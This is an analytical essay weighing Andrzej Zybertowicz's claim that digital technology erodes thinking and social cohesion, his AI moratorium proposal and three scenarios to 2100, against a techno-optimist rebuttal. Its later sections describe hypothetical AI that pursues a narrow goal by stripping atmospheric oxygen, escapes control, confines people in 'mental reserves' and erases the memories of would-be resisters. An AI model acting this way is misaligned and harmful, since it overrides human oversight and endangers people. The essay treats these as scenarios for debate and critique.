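In Skierniewice, Zybertowicz said that people increasingly let algorithms decide for them and so lose the capacity for independent, critical thought. Letting algorithms decide is a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a device. People have always done this with notebooks and calculators, so the question is whether it leaves them worse at the task without the device.

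In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group, and those with the hint version scored 127% higher. All the pupils then took an exam without help. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as the book group.

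This experiment is good evidence for a limited version of Zybertowicz's claim. The pupils who could ask for answers learned less without realising it, a small, measured example of the hidden damage he writes about. But the same model did no such harm once teachers had changed how it responded, so the loss came from the tool's design and was avoidable. The experiment covered a few practice sessions in one subject in 2023, with a chatbot that is now old. It measured how well pupils learned a particular piece of maths, and nobody has shown that they became worse at thinking in general.

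A better-known experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, provides weaker evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 adults who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had trouble quoting what they had just written. However, only 18 people returned for the last session, in which they switched methods. Lower brain activity is also to be expected during an easier task. The difference would be worrying if it lasted, but the study is too small to establish that it does.

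### Lonely people and AI companions

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries bears on the third claim, about relationships. 404 Media reported the results in November 2026 in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

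The link between loneliness and chatbot use doesn't establish that technology isolates the young, though Zybertowicz could take it as confirmation. A lonely teenager has more reason than a popular one to talk to a chatbot at night, so the loneliness may have come first. Both could also result from something else, such as moving to a new town, being bullied or falling ill. Or they could reinforce each other, if loneliness leads teenagers to chatbots and chatbots make it easier to stay at home. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see which change came first or, better, give a randomly chosen group a chatbot companion and compare the two groups' friendships months later.

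The English school data have the same weakness. Goodyear and colleagues found that each extra hour on the phone on a weekday was associated with a wellbeing score about half a point lower. Even if phones caused the whole difference, it would take nearly six extra hours a day to lower the score by the three points the researchers consider meaningful. Weiss and Bonell think phone use and wellbeing probably influence each other.

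The trial by Castelo and colleagues is more useful here because they chose at random who went offline first. Without mobile internet, people reported spending more time on offline activities, a category that included meeting others, exercise and reading, and felt somewhat more connected to others. So phones probably displace some face-to-face contact among adults who already think they use them too much, but that is a much smaller effect than the dissolution of communities. About 93% of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, which is hard to reconcile with talk of "digital zombies".

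### From pupils to a civilisation

Burland and colleagues began with a decline in pupils' achievement that started in the United States and many other countries in about 2013, as fast mobile internet spread. American pupils aged about 14 have since lost roughly a year's worth of learning. Other researchers blame educational software or weaker pressure from school tests. With the pouches, pupils regained about half of what they had been losing each year before the pandemic. This does not mean that phones caused half the loss, since a remedy can help without removing the cause.

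Even a full explanation of that trend would concern only what individual pupils know. None of these studies tests Zybertowicz's larger claim, that institutions can no longer recognise a civilisation's problems. A small drop in members' concentration might affect a parliament a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how they divide the work, check one another and use advice. Poland's ban fits that claim poorly, because a ministry that had doubted the need for it in 2024 had a law in force two years later.

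## How does the argument lead to his warnings about AI?

Zybertowicz wants to slow down technology in general, a much larger step than a school phone ban, which a single ministry can order. He reached that view before AI became his main worry.

### A moratorium older than the AI debate

In his interview with Domarecki, Zybertowicz derives his case for a technological moratorium from the 2015 book. The interview is undated, but it cannot be earlier than about 2016, because the weekly that printed it marked its tenth birthday in January 2026, according to Teologia Polityczna's *Urodziny „Teologii Politycznej Co Tydzień”*. It probably predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since Zybertowicz talks at length about people handing their decisions to automated systems but never mentions artificial intelligence by name. His reasoning is therefore older than the current debate about pausing AI, and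 the call for a moratorium almost certainly is too.

He wants to slow the spread of the network, which he describes as digitising whatever comes to hand until the Internet of Things turns into an "Internet of Everything". He also wants to slow an "explosion of complexity" and, by slowing both, to slow social change. Even then he expects only partial relief. He doesn't say which technologies the moratorium would cover, how long it would last, who would enforce it or when it could end. The proposals of 2026 are much narrower. Rzeczpospolita's *Senator USA domaga się ograniczeń dla AI* (2026) reports that on 2 December the American senator Bernie Sanders said he would seek a halt to work on the most advanced AI systems. Lawmakers could define such systems, but it is hard to see how they could legislate against complexity.

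The offline part of the plan is more practical, because people could begin without waiting for a government. Zybertowicz wants to make life outside the network fashionable, as the slow-life movement did for unhurried living. He says that sturdy offline enclaves would let societies "buffer" the traps of automation, digitisation and hybridisation (presumably the merging of people with machines). He doesn't explain how, but the reasoning is probably that if every hospital, school and parish depends on the same network, they can all fail at once, and nobody will have kept the older skills to fall back on.

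Polish elections are a good example, though not one he gives. Voters mark paper ballots and people count them, so an attack on the computers might delay the result but would leave the ballots intact. In the same interview he criticises "post-voting democracy", the idea that purchases, likes and downloads show what people want more accurately than their votes do. He objects that someone has to decide which of these traces count and how much, and that this decision is arbitrary.

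His complaint that innovation has become an idol is partly about whom it harms. Following the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, he says people feel secure when they have mastered some small part of life through daily routine. Innovation keeps breaking these routines. People who need routine less may get ahead in corporations and politics, while everyone else struggles to keep up. He suggests that psychopaths may have an advantage in these settings, but cites only unnamed researchers. The rest of his point is plausible without that claim, since a manager who enjoys change will easily underestimate how hard it is on the staff. But he offers no way to tell harmful innovation from useful innovation in advance.

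### From a weakened society to an ungoverned technology

Zybertowicz's main argument about AI follows from the erosion thesis and makes no assumption about machines' goals. To govern a dangerous technology, a society has to see what the technology is doing and then agree on limits. He thinks digital technology has damaged both abilities. In his essay on the twenty-first century, he adds that AI may become the greatest "multiplier" (*multiplikator*) of other threats. Wars, epidemics and financial crashes would be harder to handle, and the people handling them would already be distracted and divided. AI is itself a digital technology, so it would also make the original damage worse.

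This would be a serious problem even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Two hostile states could still use their systems to attack each other's power grids, and a government could use one to watch its citizens. AI could not repair the society either, because people must first regain power over the algorithms, as Wójcik-Brzezińska reported him saying in Skierniewice.

The conclusion follows if society really has lost these abilities, but recent events support only the claim that it cannot agree on what to do. PC Format's *Wierzę nawet, że sztuczna inteligencja może stanowić zagrożenie dla całej ludzkości* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for international oversight and warned that people could lose control of the technology. Earlier that month Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg,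 had rejected calls to halt or slow AI development, according to Money.pl's *Biją na alarm* (2026). A society that could not recognise the problem would hardly be discussing it in the Security Council. The disagreement is over how to respond, as it was before the invasion of Ukraine.

That is still bad news, and it fits what Zybertowicz says about acting together, but it doesn't show that a degraded infosphere is the cause. He writes that nobody knows how to stop the "digital arms race", but there were arms races before social media. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads during the Cold War, and they also negotiated limits on them. To support his argument, he would have to show that such agreements are harder to reach now and that digital media are part of the reason.

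### When the machine itself is the danger

Many researchers also fear that a capable AI system might pursue goals that harm people, even if its makers meant to use it sensibly. Zybertowicz makes this argument too, but he tends not to separate it from the argument about government. In the essay he calls AI a fiendishly difficult problem because nobody knows what it may evolve into, and also because nobody knows how to stop people from racing to build it.

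Zybertowicz gave his most vivid example of a harmful machine in a lecture that Michalewski (2024) set out to rebut in *AI: Humanity's Doom or Salvation?*. He imagined asking an AI how to reduce the cost of maintaining its own infrastructure. One answer would be to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, because the equipment would then corrode more slowly. Such a system could be harmful without malice, because it would have a goal but no instructions about what else matters.

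The difference affects the remedy. A society with excellent schools, long attention spans and honest newspapers could still build a system like that if its engineers made a mistake. Better public debate might make people more willing to wait while the engineers check their work, but it could not replace those checks. Conversely, a complete technical solution would not make the obedient systems of hostile states any less dangerous.

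### Three scenarios and a missing 37 per cent

The essay appeared in issue 500 of Teologia Polityczna's weekly. Issue 171 came out in July 2019, which puts the essay at about November 2025. In it, Zybertowicz describes three futures, each running to 2100, and says that his dates and probabilities are subjective.

The best of his scenarios is a "hard and painful path to human well-being". Wars, epidemics, market crashes and fights between AI models kill millions of people before governments act. Antitrust cases in the United States and the European Union break the technology companies' monopolies, and states sign a UN treaty on AI ethics in 2035. Regulation then brings a recession, while automation brings mass unemployment. Eventually people recover the ability to concentrate on what matters and to value meeting face to face. He gives this scenario a probability of about 3%. The figure is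 low because of the erosion thesis. He thinks rational argument cannot overcome disinformation, polarisation and lobbying, and that only a great shock could. His own essays and lectures would then be useful mainly to frightened governments looking for a diagnosis after the disaster. Firm regulation rescues people in this scenario, and he doesn't mention a moratorium.

He considers digital authoritarianism most likely, at "around 60%". In this scenario, companies keep people docile with ever more refined "brain rot", and states adopt surveillance in the name of security. Some regions boom while others fall back, and cyberwars black out parts of Europe. The small circles that can still diagnose the state of civilisation lose that ability. Civilisation survives, but nobody knows any longer whether it is run by oligarchs or by AI models fighting one another behind the scenes. Most of the scenario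 requires only human greed and rivalry, so it depends mainly on the argument about government. The other argument is only hinted at, in the possibility that AI models are in charge.

In the last scenario, uncontrolled AI eliminates humanity or dehumanises it. From about 2040 AI develops by itself and keeps people in "mental reserves" to stop them getting in its way. It wipes the brain data of those talented enough to see what is happening and organise against it. Later it either destroys the species or absorbs the remaining people into an illusion of well-being. Zybertowicz combines his two arguments here, since the AI does the harm and the lack of a realistic diagnosis prevents people from resisting. He also says that the end of the human world perhaps disturbs him less than a change so deep that the world loses its "human flavour", which would be the final stage of the erosion he already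 sees.

He puts no number on this scenario, though he says it seems much more likely than the 3% one. If the three futures were the only possible ones and could not overlap, its probability would be 100 − 3 − 60, or 37%. He would not endorse that figure, because he says nobody can now rationally estimate the probability, which depends on unpredictable things such as a singularity, the point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding. He also never claims that his list is complete. It omits a century in which AI does considerable harm but more good, and most democracies survive, though with difficulty. His authoritarian future, in which AI models may be in charge, also overlaps with the one where AI dehumanises people.

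His refusal to estimate how likely AI is to destroy humanity does not quite work, because his other figures limit the answer. If the three scenarios do not overlap, giving 63% to two of them leaves at most 37% for the third, and calling it "much more likely" than 3% sets a rough minimum. If he had no idea how likely AI is to destroy humanity, he could not put authoritarianism at 60% either, because authoritarianism requires that humanity survive. His numbers are best read as a ranking, which shows that he expects things to go badly and considers catastrophe much more likely than recovery.

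### The digital plague

By September 2026 he was emphasizing the technological race. In the *Sieci* column "Digital plague", Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz write that people must repeat "ad nauseam" that the greatest danger is such a race without adequate safeguards. They begin with the Black Death, which killed about a third of the people living between India and Iceland, as described in *A Distant Mirror*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the fourteenth century. They admire the book as a study of how societies react to crises, and find the analogy with AI intriguing. The rest of the comparison, after the column's free opening, is available only to subscribers.

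As the headline indicates, people make AI, which sets it apart from the plague of 1348. They are racing to build it and could in principle stop, so the column's opening belongs with his argument about government and does not depend on a machine having goals of its own.

The Black Death is an awkward comparison for the erosion thesis, however, because people misunderstood the plague long before digital technology existed. In 1348 the medical faculty of the University of Paris blamed it on a conjunction of planets. The analogy works better as a warning about what happens when people don't understand a danger than as evidence that digital technology keeps them from understanding it.

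### A techno-optimist's objections

Maciej Michalewski, who wrote the 2024 polemic, describes his outlook as techno-optimistic. He runs Element, which sells recruitment-automation software, and published the piece on its blog, where it ends with an invitation to discover the product. He therefore has a commercial interest in people welcoming AI, which is a reason to check his arguments but doesn't refute them. He warns that he reproduces Zybertowicz's statements only "more or less accurately". In an update of 6 June 2024, he says that Zybertowicz replied and that he has responded. The exchange took place on X, but a search did not find the text of either post, so Zybertowicz's defence is unknown.

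A few of the objections concern the erosion argument. Michalewski says that earlier poisonings of the infosphere, by the Church and by Hitler's and Stalin's regimes, were far worse, because those in power killed people who tried to correct them. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks public knowledge used to be healthy. He is less convincing when he adds that free speech now guarantees quick correction, because a correction helps only if people see and believe it, and Zybertowicz complains that they don't. Michalewski also asks how techno-enthusiasts could stop anyone from examining the condition of civilisation, when everyone is free to study it and can even download some companies' AI models. This also misses the point, because people can be free to examine something and still be too distracted or divided to do it.

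Michalewski does better with a question that someone asked Zybertowicz twice during the event: if humanity manages to control biological weapons, why be so pessimistic about AI? According to Michalewski, Zybertowicz talked about chemical weapons instead. A better answer would have been that states agreed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, before the digital revolution he blames, and that the Soviet Union then secretly broke it on a huge scale. Still, the objection is central to Zybertowicz's case, because to answer it he needs evidence that societies have become worse at controlling dangerous technology.

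Most of the polemic is about the forecasts. Zybertowicz had said that at least a tenth of researchers see a serious risk of AI eliminating humans, and that no manufacturer would release an aircraft with a 10% risk of disaster. Michalewski replies that nobody has calculated such a risk for AI and that it is probably incalculable. He is right that a share of worried researchers is not a failure rate, and Zybertowicz concedes in his later essay that the risk can't be rationally estimated. But few people would board an aircraft whose makers said they had no idea how likely it was to crash, so the lack of an estimate is not a reason to dismiss the warning.

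Michalewski also expects a superior intelligence to look after people as people look after dogs, and to protect the diversity of life because it feeds on information. He admits that humans have wiped out species through thoughtlessness, which is what happens in the oxygen example. The comparison with dogs also does little to support his view, since owners decide what a dog eats, where it lives and whether it breeds. People kept this way would live in something close to the "mental reserves" of Zybertowicz's last scenario.

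He calls the oxygen example absurd because people always put safeguards on risky new technologies. That reply depends on the erosion argument being wrong. If companies and governments can still recognise a danger and act together, they may well build the safeguards in time, but Zybertowicz denies that they can. Michalewski also attacks the idea that a catastrophe of the right size could teach humanity to slow down, saying that wars have killed millions and taught people nothing. If he is right, the 3% scenario becomes even less likely, and Zybertowicz's pessimism looks more reasonable.

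Michalewski's best point is against the moratorium. Slower technology means slower cures, and he says that techno-pessimism amounts to telling a child dying of cancer that "we are not doing everything we can to help you". The wording is emotional, but the harm is real and Zybertowicz does not weigh it. Zybertowicz could answer that he wants to slow the digitisation of everyday life and does not object to cancer research. But a moratorium meant to slow social change as a whole would need an explicit exception for such research. Michalewski accepts that some procedures and regulations are necessary and wants development to be both safe and as fast as possible, but he does not say which should take priority when the two conflict.
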